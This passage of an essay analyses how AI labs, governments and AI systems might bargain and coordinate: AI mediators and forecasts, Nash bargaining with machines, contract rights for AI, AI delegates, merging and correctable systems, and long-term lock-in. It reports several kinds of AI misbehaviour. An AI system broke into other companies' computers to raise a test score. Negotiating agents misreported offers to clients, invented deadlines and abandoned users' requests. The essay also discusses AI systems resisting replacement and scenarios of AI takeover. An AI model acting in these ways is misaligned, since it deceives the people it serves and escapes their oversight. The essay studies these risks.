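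In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 879 people in groups of three. The groups held five-minute discussions about how to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Members could have different preferences, but they had a reason to agree, since groups that agreed more had a bigger say in where the money went. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having them and felt more included, although participation was no more equal.

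The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which this happened. In a public budget of 10 billion dollars, a shift of that size would move 550 million. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, and stronger models or longer discussions might produce more agreement. But the finding suggests that people can't judge a mediator's neutrality by how fair the conversation feels. Parisi and colleagues detected the influence by comparing many groups under different conditions, which two governments negotiating a single treaty couldn't do.

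People also have limited time and patience for such discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but the participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some people may not want to take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those who were already skeptical of AI.

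### Forecasts that all sides trust

Even with an excellent mediator, leaders won't accept an agreement that requires sacrifices if they doubt the danger it is supposed to prevent. Duvenaud hopes AI forecasts could convince them. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody should make a major sacrifice on his word alone. But a politician could justify one much more easily, he said, if a neutral model predicted disaster otherwise, and everyone used that model and considered it the most sensible source available.

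A forecasting model would need a good track record, which takes decades to build for ten-year forecasts. Duvenaud proposes a shortcut that uses models trained only on old text. Researchers could train a model on text from before 1931, develop a method for getting forecasts out of it, and check how much probability it assigned to the actual headlines of 1940. They would improve the method until it worked well on old text, then use it to forecast 2035 with a model trained on text up to 2025.

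Duvenaud prefers testing models on headlines rather than yes-or-no questions, because questions about the past can give away the answer. People mostly ask whether two countries went to war when they did. If a visitor from the future asked Duvenaud whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, the question itself would give him a reason to worry. With headlines, the model has to spread its probability over everything a newspaper might print. But scores then depend too much on wording, and a model could score badly just because it failed to guess a future president's nickname.

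Duvenaud has since helped build a model of this kind, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

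This result shows that the model has less information about the years after 1930, but it doesn't show that the model can forecast them. Some later facts also leaked into its training text, which can happen when a library misdates a book or an old book has a modern introduction. The model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which could make the 1940s look more predictable than they were. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions another family of models, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which researchers could use to check whether a forecasting method works from many starting points.

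Duvenaud most wants forecasts of what will happen if leaders do or do not cooperate. Old text can't fully test these forecasts, because only one of the two ever happens. A model might correctly predict the Second World War from 1930, but nobody could check its claim that a particular treaty would have prevented it.

Rivals would also have to trust the model. Duvenaud expects governments to fight over the values that developers put into AI, much as people have fought over Wikipedia articles. Public tests on old text would help, because either side could repeat them. But like a model with a backdoor, a forecasting model could do well on every test and still be biased on the question that mattered. Each side might be safer using the same method with a model it trained itself. If an American model and a Chinese model produced the same warning, neither government would have to rely on the other's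 model.

### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

Agreements on AI are still at an early stage. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

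Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), but no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither side has published a specific promise, so an auditor would have nothing to check.

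In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain plans to pursue the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. Forethought's tools could help with disclosure and independent checks, but the compact is still only a proposal.

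Companies have mostly acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The small effect is not very surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors had not promised to wait.

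A joint slowdown could achieve more, but the participants would have to prove they were keeping to it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a global mechanism for slowing AI development that Anthropic suggested in June. Anthropic wanted the leading companies to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, and it pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company was sincere and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

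Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other. The limits on research would probably be harder to verify than the limits on training, because large training runs need buildings full of chips, while a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.

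### Whether the participants want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the AI race is not mainly a coordination failure. He argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, that too many participants don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be willing to take them. He said Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

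Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it helps justify working for Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. His wife co-founded the company, which also gives him a large financial stake in it. The argument could still be right, and it challenges Duvenaud's use of the AI companies as his main example of people failing to coordinate.

Suppose two equally matched companies are competing for a prize worth 100 billion dollars. If both race, each expects to get half. If both slow down, each still expects half but loses 5 billion to the delay. If only one races, it gets the whole prize. Whenever anyone races, a disaster may destroy the prize and cost each company 100 billion. The table shows what a company expects to gain, in billions of dollars, depending on how likely it thinks a disaster is.

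| Estimated risk | Both race | Both slow down | It races alone | It slows down alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5 | 45 | 98 | −1 |
| 20% | 20 | 45 | 60 | −20 |
| 40% | −10 | 45 | 20 | −40 |

Two companies that estimate the risk at 20 percent face the same problem as the two states in the arms race. They need an agreement with monitoring and a penalty of more than 15 billion dollars for cheating. If both estimate the risk at 40 percent, each would rather slow down than race, provided that the other does too. Each would then need only proof that the other had slowed, which a confidential auditor could provide.

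A company that estimates the risk at 1 percent would rather have the race than an agreement that everyone keeps. Mediators and auditors can't get it out of the race because it doesn't want to leave. In this example, any company that puts the risk below about 3.3 percent has the same preference, and Karnofsky claims that the real race has many participants like this. Better tools can't make anyone want a deal, but they would help those who already want one to find it and keep it.

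A trusted forecast could change some minds. If it raised a company's estimate of the danger from 1 to 20 percent, the company would start to want an agreement. A forecast wouldn't sway people who accept the danger and think the gamble is worth it.

More people in the industry came to favor slowing down in the year after Karnofsky's interview. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused model training after the incident and later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop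 the tools needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

This weakens Karnofsky's argument but does not refute it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted critics' complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. That criticism is too simple if the signatories are in the same position as the companies that estimate the risk at 20 percent, because each would lose by stopping alone. A few well-funded companies that want to race are also enough to keep the race going.

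The worried companies could pay the others to slow down. In the example, a company that estimates the risk at 20 percent gains 25 billion dollars if both slow down, while one that estimates it at 1 percent loses 3.5 billion. If the first paid the second 10 billion, both would be better off by their own estimates. Paying many competitors would be expensive, though, and new companies might join the race just to be paid to leave.

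Governments have an easier option, which is to force companies to slow down. Karnofsky thinks the risk can't become very low until everybody has to follow the same rules. Supporters of a slowdown would then have to outvote the companies that want to race instead of persuading them, and the difficult agreement would be the one between governments. The United States and China have both said they want humans to stay in control of AI, but neither has said how much progress it would give up for that.

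## Whether people can take part in the bargaining

People run all the companies and governments that have taken part in talks about AI so far. AI systems could become parties themselves if they come to control resources and can turn down an offer. To bargain with them, people would need something of value to offer, a way to make credible promises, and representatives who can keep up with the systems.

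### What waiting costs

Suppose people and machines have 100 units of resources to divide. Without an agreement, people would get 40 and machines 20, and conflict would destroy the other 40. The Nash bargaining rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, measures each side's gain from its outside option and picks the division with the largest product of the two gains. If people get x, the product is

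(x − 40) × (80 − x).

This is largest when x is 60. Each side gets its outside option plus half of what the two sides together save by agreeing, so people get 40 + 20 = 60 and machines get 20 + 20 = 40.

Now suppose people put off the negotiation until machines run most of the economy. Without a deal, people would get 2 units and machines 70. An agreement saves only 28 units, and people get half of that, so they end up with 2 + 14 = 16. That is 44 fewer than before, although there is as much to divide and nobody has cheated them. If people's outside option had stayed at 40 while the machines' rose from 20 to 50, people's share would still have fallen from 60 to 45.

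The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real outside options. The rule also assumes that something will enforce the agreement. If machines could take the 16 units back a year later, the deal would be worth very little.

People should therefore want to sign early, but machines could do the same arithmetic. If they lose nothing by waiting, machines that expect 84 units later will not accept 40 now. People would have to make them lose something by waiting. Suppose people still control enough chips and power plants that the machines would lose 30 of their 84 units without a deal today. Waiting would then leave people with 16 units and machines with 54. If both sides sign today and split the 30 units this saves evenly, people get 31. That is nearly twice what they would get later, but only about half of the 60 they could get from machines that did not look ahead.

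In standard bargaining theory, the more patient side gets the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI agents negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times and told them how patient each side was. These patience settings explained 90 percent of the variation in the profit split that the researchers could trace to their design. Liang and Xu point out that a company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is. People might also pretend to be more patient than they are, but this would probably fail against machines that could detect that human influence was falling.

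### What people would have to offer

For now, people own nearly everything an AI system might want, including land, chips and power plants. Salib and Goldstein (2026) warn in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that selling these assets supports cooperation only until the sale is complete. After that, AI systems need a continuing reason to deal with people, and people's work is the obvious candidate.

Whether machines would still hire people depends on which resources the machines are short of. Suppose a robot needs an hour on an AI chip and 1 unit of energy to repair a server. A person doing the same repair needs no chip but uses 5 units of energy, including food and heating. If an hour on a chip is worth 100 dollars and a unit of energy 1 dollar, the robot costs 101 dollars and the person costs 5. The machines would gain by hiring the person, even at a wage well above 5 dollars. If an hour on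 a chip is worth 1 dollar and a unit of energy 100, the robot still costs 101 dollars but the person costs 500. Salib and Goldstein write that in that case AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

A shortage of chips is the better case for people, because they don't need AI chips to live. But chips run on electricity, so a shortage of one could easily lead to a shortage of the other. The costs of hiring and supervising people, described earlier, could also cancel out the gains from employing them. Work might give people some bargaining power for a long time, but relying on that would be risky.

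People could also threaten to destroy resources valuable to AI. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would do this if machines ever took over. In the example where people have waited too long, a threat that lowered the machines' outside option from 70 to 40 would raise people's share from 16 to 31. The threat would only work if machines could not disable the system first, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

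### Promises that AI systems could believe

An AI company can currently delete or retrain a model it owns, even if it has promised not to. A system whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to replace it, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 units. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

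They don't think a peace treaty between people and AI would help, because no court could enforce it. After a successful attack, nobody would be left to bring a case. They propose instead to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make billions of small deals that courts can enforce, such as trading computing power for a cancer drug. In the model, each deal earns each side 3 units, so after 1,667 deals each has made more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

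Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trading therefore yields more than attacking in the model only if both sides are extremely patient or the gains from each deal are much larger.

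Trade doesn't remove the fear of an attack either. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 units instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 units, each side has to believe the other is more than 50 percent likely to trade peacefully for trade to be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep secrets, partly because such rights could upset the balance.

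The proposal would also remove the protection Davidson relies on, which is that AI systems own nothing. People could still tax what the systems earned, but very heavy taxes would destroy the systems' reason to trade. Contract rights look like a good bargain if AI systems already have their own goals and people doubt that they can control the systems. If the systems reliably do what their owners want, people would take on a new risk for little benefit.

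Some deals might not need new rights. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests using human go-betweens. A company would sign contracts with people whom the AI system trusts and who promise to act for it. If the company broke its word, these people could sue it like anyone else. Such a promise might persuade a system with the wrong goals to admit that in return for a reward instead of trying to escape. The system would need to trust its go-betweens, but it wouldn't have to believe that a human court would side with a machine. Nardo acknowledges that the scheme could still fail if someone seized power and destroyed the legal system.

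A court also has to know whom a contract binds, which is difficult when one party can make a thousand copies of itself. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Anyone it wronged could seek compensation from the company's assets without working out which copy had signed. People would still be the legal owners, which fits Davidson's argument better than letting machines own property directly.

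### Delegates

People who bargain directly with AI systems would soon fall behind, because the systems can read a long contract and draft ten alternatives before a person finishes the first page. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect that networks of AI agents working at machine speed may decide contests that used to depend on people's choices. The main remedy is an AI delegate, which negotiates or acts for a particular person or group.

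Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of AI delegates on the company's own staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and could not consult the people they represented. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

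Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel, though only one version counted. In two versions, including the real one, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

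The employees hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. That difference could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that some people did notice. Anthropic also showed the employees the results of all four markets, so they could compare them. Most clients would lack that advantage, because people who negotiate a settlement would see only one result.

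Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling or the prices it got, so tough instructions couldn't make up for a weak agent. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market that was not very competitive, and instructions might matter more against a hostile opponent.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, had already found a similar gap when nine older models haggled over real cars, houses and electronic devices. On average, weak sellers got 9.5 percent less money and weak buyers paid about 2 percent more than when two strong models bargained with each other. A price 9.5 percent lower can cut a seller's profit almost in half, for example from 20 dollars to 10.50 on a product that costs 80 dollars and normally sells for 100. Some agents also made mistakes that few people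 would make. One of the weakest models went over its client's budget in about 12 percent of cases, and some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price.

A more capable delegate does not always get the larger share, though. In the supply negotiations, Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, while the strongest never did. But the company that made a model was a better predictor of who got the larger share than the model's capability was. When selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gains, while Google's kept 48 percent. People would need to test a delegate in the role they wanted it to play, because its general ability would not be enough to predict how well it would do.

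Rich parties could also afford more delegates, and Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents as a separate source of inequality. They expect the price of basic intelligence to fall, but access to private data and important software may stay unequal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two possible remedies: a basic service for everyone and a system that matches agents with others of similar ability. Matching might work in an online marketplace, but it wouldn't help a small country negotiate with a superpower, or people negotiate with advanced AI systems, because neither could choose a weaker opponent. They would need delegates about as good as those on the other side.

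### Whose side the delegate is on

A delegate has to keep its client's secrets from someone trying to learn them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a woman who is asking $15,000 for her car but would accept $12,000. She tells her agent to keep the lower figure secret. A bad agent reveals it as soon as the buyer asks, then accepts an even lower offer and mentions that she seems keen to sell.

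Li and Shi tested 13 models on cases like this. Nine failed in at most a fifth of them, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own clients. They then tried special instructions and extra training, but whatever reduced the leaks tended to increase the refusals, and no method eliminated this trade-off. A delegate can also be disloyal without revealing anything if somebody manipulates the advice it gives. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes such cases among its more than 10,000 test examples.

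Watching their delegates more closely could help clients in some ways. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a client, played by another AI model. With a client present, the agent's side earned 13.7 percent more on average. About half of that gain came from a conversation before the negotiation began. A client who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

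But in 14.3 percent of games, agents with a client misled or pressured that client. One reported that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another gave its client two minutes to object to a deal, although the game had no time limit. Having a client present also made no significant difference in the two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently, and a settlement would depend on finding that kind of trade. Stopping often to consult people would also cost a delegate some of the speed that made it useful.

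In all of these tests, the agents on both sides were supposed to act for someone else. In a settlement, people's AI delegates might face AI systems that pursue their own goals, and some of those systems could be copies of the delegates. The earlier case of three Claude agents settling their dispute with a speed contest gives some reason to worry, because the deal led two of them to abandon what their users had asked for. People would have to inspect their own delegates as carefully as rival states would inspect an enforcer.

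### When loyal delegates fail to agree

Perfectly loyal delegates might still fail to reach a deal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined several local powers in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, but they might also compete to be the first to bind themselves to a demand. The less sophisticated side might reject a complicated plan to share power for fear of eventually being left with none. The researcher was not certain of this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at the same time.

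Delegates that bound themselves to incompatible demands would reach no deal, like the two states described earlier. In the first bargaining example, that would leave people with 40 units and machines with 20, and waste the other 40, even though each delegate was trying to do better for its client.

Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations. They took almost three rounds on average, where theory predicted 1.25, and when delay reduced the value of a deal, their slowness wasted 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. The high rate of agreement is encouraging but inconclusive, because the agents could not bind themselves in advance. A mediator that heard from both delegates before either made a commitment might prevent the worst failures.

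Delegates also can't change what their clients have to offer. The same co-author extended the story of the monkeys and the city by giving some monkeys human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other people in the city don't care about monkeys and concentrate on getting richer, so the representatives gradually lose political influence. Even the monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. In the bargaining example, an excellent delegate might get people the full 16 units when a poor one would have settled for 8, but couldn't get them back to 60.

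### Living under the machines' laws

People might not need much bargaining power if the laws that machines used among themselves also protected people's property, as Robin Hanson hoped they would. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compared planning for a future with far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and don't need the locals to share their values, but they do need the locals to respect their property.

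Even selfish machines might leave people's property alone, because if the law failed to protect people, it might fail to protect the machines next. Suppose ten equally powerful machines own 98 percent of everything and people own the other 2 percent. If the machines seized people's property and shared it equally, each would add only 0.2 percent of the total to the 9.8 percent it already owns. If the seizure raised a machine's own risk of losing everything by more than about 2 percentage points, that machine would lose more than it gained on average.

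The fear protects people only if robbing them really does weaken the law for everybody else. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* objects that animals have only the legal rights people choose to give them, yet property law among people still works well. Property law has also survived the robbery of people. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838 anyway, and American settlers went on enforcing land titles against one another.

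*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks why powerful majorities today don't rob small groups more often. Machines might show the same restraint if the reason is how legal institutions work, but they might not if it is human feelings such as empathy.

Hanson's answer to the problem of exclusion, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, is that people and machines should live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that machines which gained power gradually and stayed well integrated would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. If people's 2 percent consisted of shares in companies that the machines also owned, taking it would mean tampering with the machines' own property records, a much more worrying precedent than clearing a separate human territory. Even then, law-abiding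 machines could outbid people for land or vote for taxes that people couldn't pay.

All of this assumes that the machines stay separate. Wei Dai thinks they could probably merge. If they did, the ten cautious owners would become one owner of 98 percent, with no other machines to fear and no need for laws. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that working to preserve today's laws for the AI era would then probably be futile.

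Nobody yet knows how to merge two AI systems so that the result reliably pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, so Hanson's hope may be reasonable while powerful machines stay separate. But his argument could fail well before they merge. The ten machines would need only one binding agreement, to take people's property but never each other's. If they could trust that agreement, robbing people would no longer set a dangerous precedent. Laws that machines obey for fear of setting that precedent therefore protect people less as machines get better at making agreements.

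### AI systems that people can correct

Merging also raises a problem for people who want to stay in control of their AI systems. Dai warned that a correctable system, which people can shut down or change, probably could not merge with one that they can't. Suppose a correctable system holds 50 units for its owners and an independent system holds another 50. If the owners can still change the merged system, they could rewrite it to serve only themselves, and the independent system would lose its 50 units. If the owners give up that power, they can't correct mistakes that the merged system makes with their own 50.

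The two could still trade. But if merging made them 20 percent more productive, the owners of correctable systems would miss out on this gain while independent systems merged and grew. Dai concluded that safety methods which try to keep AI competitive also have to preserve its ability to coordinate. Nobody has shown how to do that for correctable systems, so competition could push owners to give up the ability to correct their systems.

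Correctability also makes ordinary promises less credible. If people can overrule their delegate at any moment, the other side has no reason to treat the delegate's word as final. People could put down a deposit that they would lose by backing out, much as rivals could leave deposits with an enforcer. They would still keep the power to change the delegate.

Dai noted that two correctable systems may also be unable to merge if different people control them. An American system and a Chinese system would have this problem, since each government would want to keep the power to change the successor. This could help people, because as long as people control all the most powerful systems, the systems can't settle matters by merging and their owners have to negotiate. The arrangement would break down if one owner gave up control to gain an advantage and the others felt they had to follow. To prevent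 that, governments could agree to keep every powerful system correctable, but they would need to inspect each other's systems to know that nobody had cheated.

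## Whether a settlement would last

Duvenaud's question matters less if coordination tends to break down. If the first settlement collapsed, people who had missed it might get another chance, and those who had signed in time might lose what they had won. Duvenaud regards the matter as open, but he gave 80,000 Hours one reason to expect stability: an already well-coordinated power can use its position to become even better coordinated.

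Some scholars expected a lasting world order even without advanced AI. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states would pass through a series of unstable stages until they formed a world state with a monopoly on legitimate violence. He expected this because groups fight for recognition and their wars become ever more destructive.

### Copying, error correction and enforcement

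Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about what the technology would allow, not whether anyone will do it.

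Human institutions drift partly because their members die and successors interpret the founding documents differently. An AI system is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. A government could therefore store the systems that understood its goals and start fresh copies whenever the working ones seemed to have changed. Officials could also consult the original system about situations the founders had not foreseen.

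Files decay too, so the government would keep several copies and compare them regularly. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each year. One copy would last about 1,000 years on average. With three copies, corrected each year to match the majority, the bit would go wrong only if at least two copies flipped in the same year, which would take about 330,000 years on average. With nine copies, it would take about 8 trillion years.

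This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. If a war or a flaw in their shared software had a one in a million chance each year of ruining every copy, the goals would last about a million years on average, however many copies there were. Storing copies far apart would protect them from most wars, but not from a flaw they all contained.

The institution would also need enough power to act on its goals. AI police and soldiers would not grow old or refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could hold off any later challenger. An enforcer that rivals had inspected together could fill this role in a settlement.

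All of this requires developers to give an AI system the goals they intend. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the institution would preserve the mistake along with everything else. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed it among the weakest points of his argument. At the time, no in-depth technical report supported the idea. *AGI and lock-in* fills much of that gap on storing goals, but it is harder to be confident about the politics.

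A settlement could also survive in name while its purpose changed. Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, requires both a singleton and values that stay the same over time. The English crown has lasted since William the Conqueror, but it now does little of what it did in his time.

### Empires, cancer and distance

So far, every large empire has either fallen or given up most of its territory. Duvenaud points out that Rome's troubles came partly from inside, as new religions formed and cultures competed. He compares history to a lava lamp, in which blobs of coordination grow, become unstable and break up. A settlement could break up this way even if it had defeated every outside rival.

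Still, Rome depended on mortal officials and on letters that took weeks to arrive, weaknesses that Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI to remove. Duvenaud's comparison with cancer is harder to dismiss, because cells are copies with almost identical instructions. A person has roughly 30 trillion of them, and every one depends on the body's survival. Yet about one person in five develops cancer, even though the body devotes a lot of resources to an immune system and to ageing mechanisms that help keep abnormal cells in check.

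An institution that runs a very large number of AI copies is unlikely to keep all of them loyal. If it runs a trillion copies, and each independently has a one in a trillion chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. The institution would have to catch rogue copies before they multiplied.

This may be feasible, judging by elephants, which have many more cells than people do but die of cancer less often. Biologists think one reason is that elephants carry about 20 copies of a gene that helps make damaged cells destroy themselves. Natural selection also does little to protect a body past breeding age, whereas the founders of a settlement could set up as much policing as they liked.

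But error correction protects a stored file much better than it protects a working government, because a government's AI systems would have to keep learning to deal with new threats, and whatever one copy learned would make it different from the rest. If the institution kept resetting them, they would stay loyal but might fall behind a challenger that was allowed to learn.

Distance also limits control. Duvenaud cannot imagine much meaningful coordination between galaxies, and he doubts there would be much even between solar systems. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which is too long for an order from Earth to stop a revolt there. Settlers could take copies of the enforcer with them and follow the same rules without waiting for orders. Each colony would have to catch its own rogue copies, and a correction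 sent from Earth might take millions of years to arrive.

None of this weakens a settlement over the Earth and its surroundings much, since light travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours. Distance becomes a serious problem once somebody leaves the solar system.

### Settlers who burn what they reach

Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* starts with a hopeful idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, under which good values would be no handicap. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy beings and another wants to fill it with paper clips. The first group can copy everything the second does to gain and defend resources, because the two differ only in what they do with the resources at the end.

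Suppose two such groups race for 100 galaxies. If both travel at a moderate speed, each gets 50. If both burn nine tenths of every galaxy to go faster, each still gets 50 but has only 5 galaxies' worth of resources left. Without an agreement, each might burn its galaxies anyway for fear of losing the race. Both would like to slow down, so this is another arms race that a binding agreement could end.

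The locusts, Carlsmith's imagined agents that want only to grow and consume, would not sign a settlement. Carlsmith imagines them burning a galaxy for a 1 percent gain in speed, since they would lose nothing they care about. On a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, traveling at 80.8 instead of 80 percent of the speed of light saves about 12 million years. Strategy stealing fails here because other settlers could keep up with the locusts only by burning their own galaxies, which would leave them without the resources they set out to use.

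Wiblin thought it sounded "nuts" that beings with such values would become influential. Duvenaud answered that natural selection could produce them, and that people are locusts in a sense, since societies that spread and colonized often came to dominate those that stayed put. Cane toads show how this can happen without anyone planning it. Since people released them in Australia in 1935, the fastest have been at the front, where they breed with each other. Toads at the front now have longer legs, and the invasion has sped up about fivefold. Settlers could likewise become more locust-like over time, even if none of them were locusts when they left Earth.

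How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether they could conquer a galaxy that somebody else had already settled. One commenter on the talk gave defenders about an 80 percent chance of having the advantage, and estimated that letting locusts run free would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent. Carlsmith is amused by how confident people are about space warfare. He also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any intelligence that can reflect on itself. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be really bad, so people should not simply let it happen.

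Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* finds a similar threat in an economic model of ordinary conflict. In the model, one society tends to dominate the rest when more powerful societies have the advantage in conflicts and outsiders have little influence. The groups most likely to overthrow it are "fanatic bands" that maximize power and ignore the incentives that ordinary societies have to offer their members. A small group with an army of AI systems might fit that description, because its soldiers would need no pay and no reason to fight.

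To keep locusts out, a settlement would have to bind everyone who could launch a ship, since a later fleet couldn't easily catch a ship traveling near the speed of light. It might have to limit military growth and even the kinds of minds anyone may create. Carlsmith finds such control frightening too. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him, and warns that it could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

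### Rival states and their citizens

A weaker settlement might prevent war but let states keep competing for wealth and influence. Political scientists disagree about how well people would live under it. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes of the University of Toronto and co-authors including Allan Dafoe examined how competition shapes states. MacInnes presented their work in July 2025 at a workshop on post-AGI equilibria (stable arrangements for a world with AGI) that Duvenaud helped organize.

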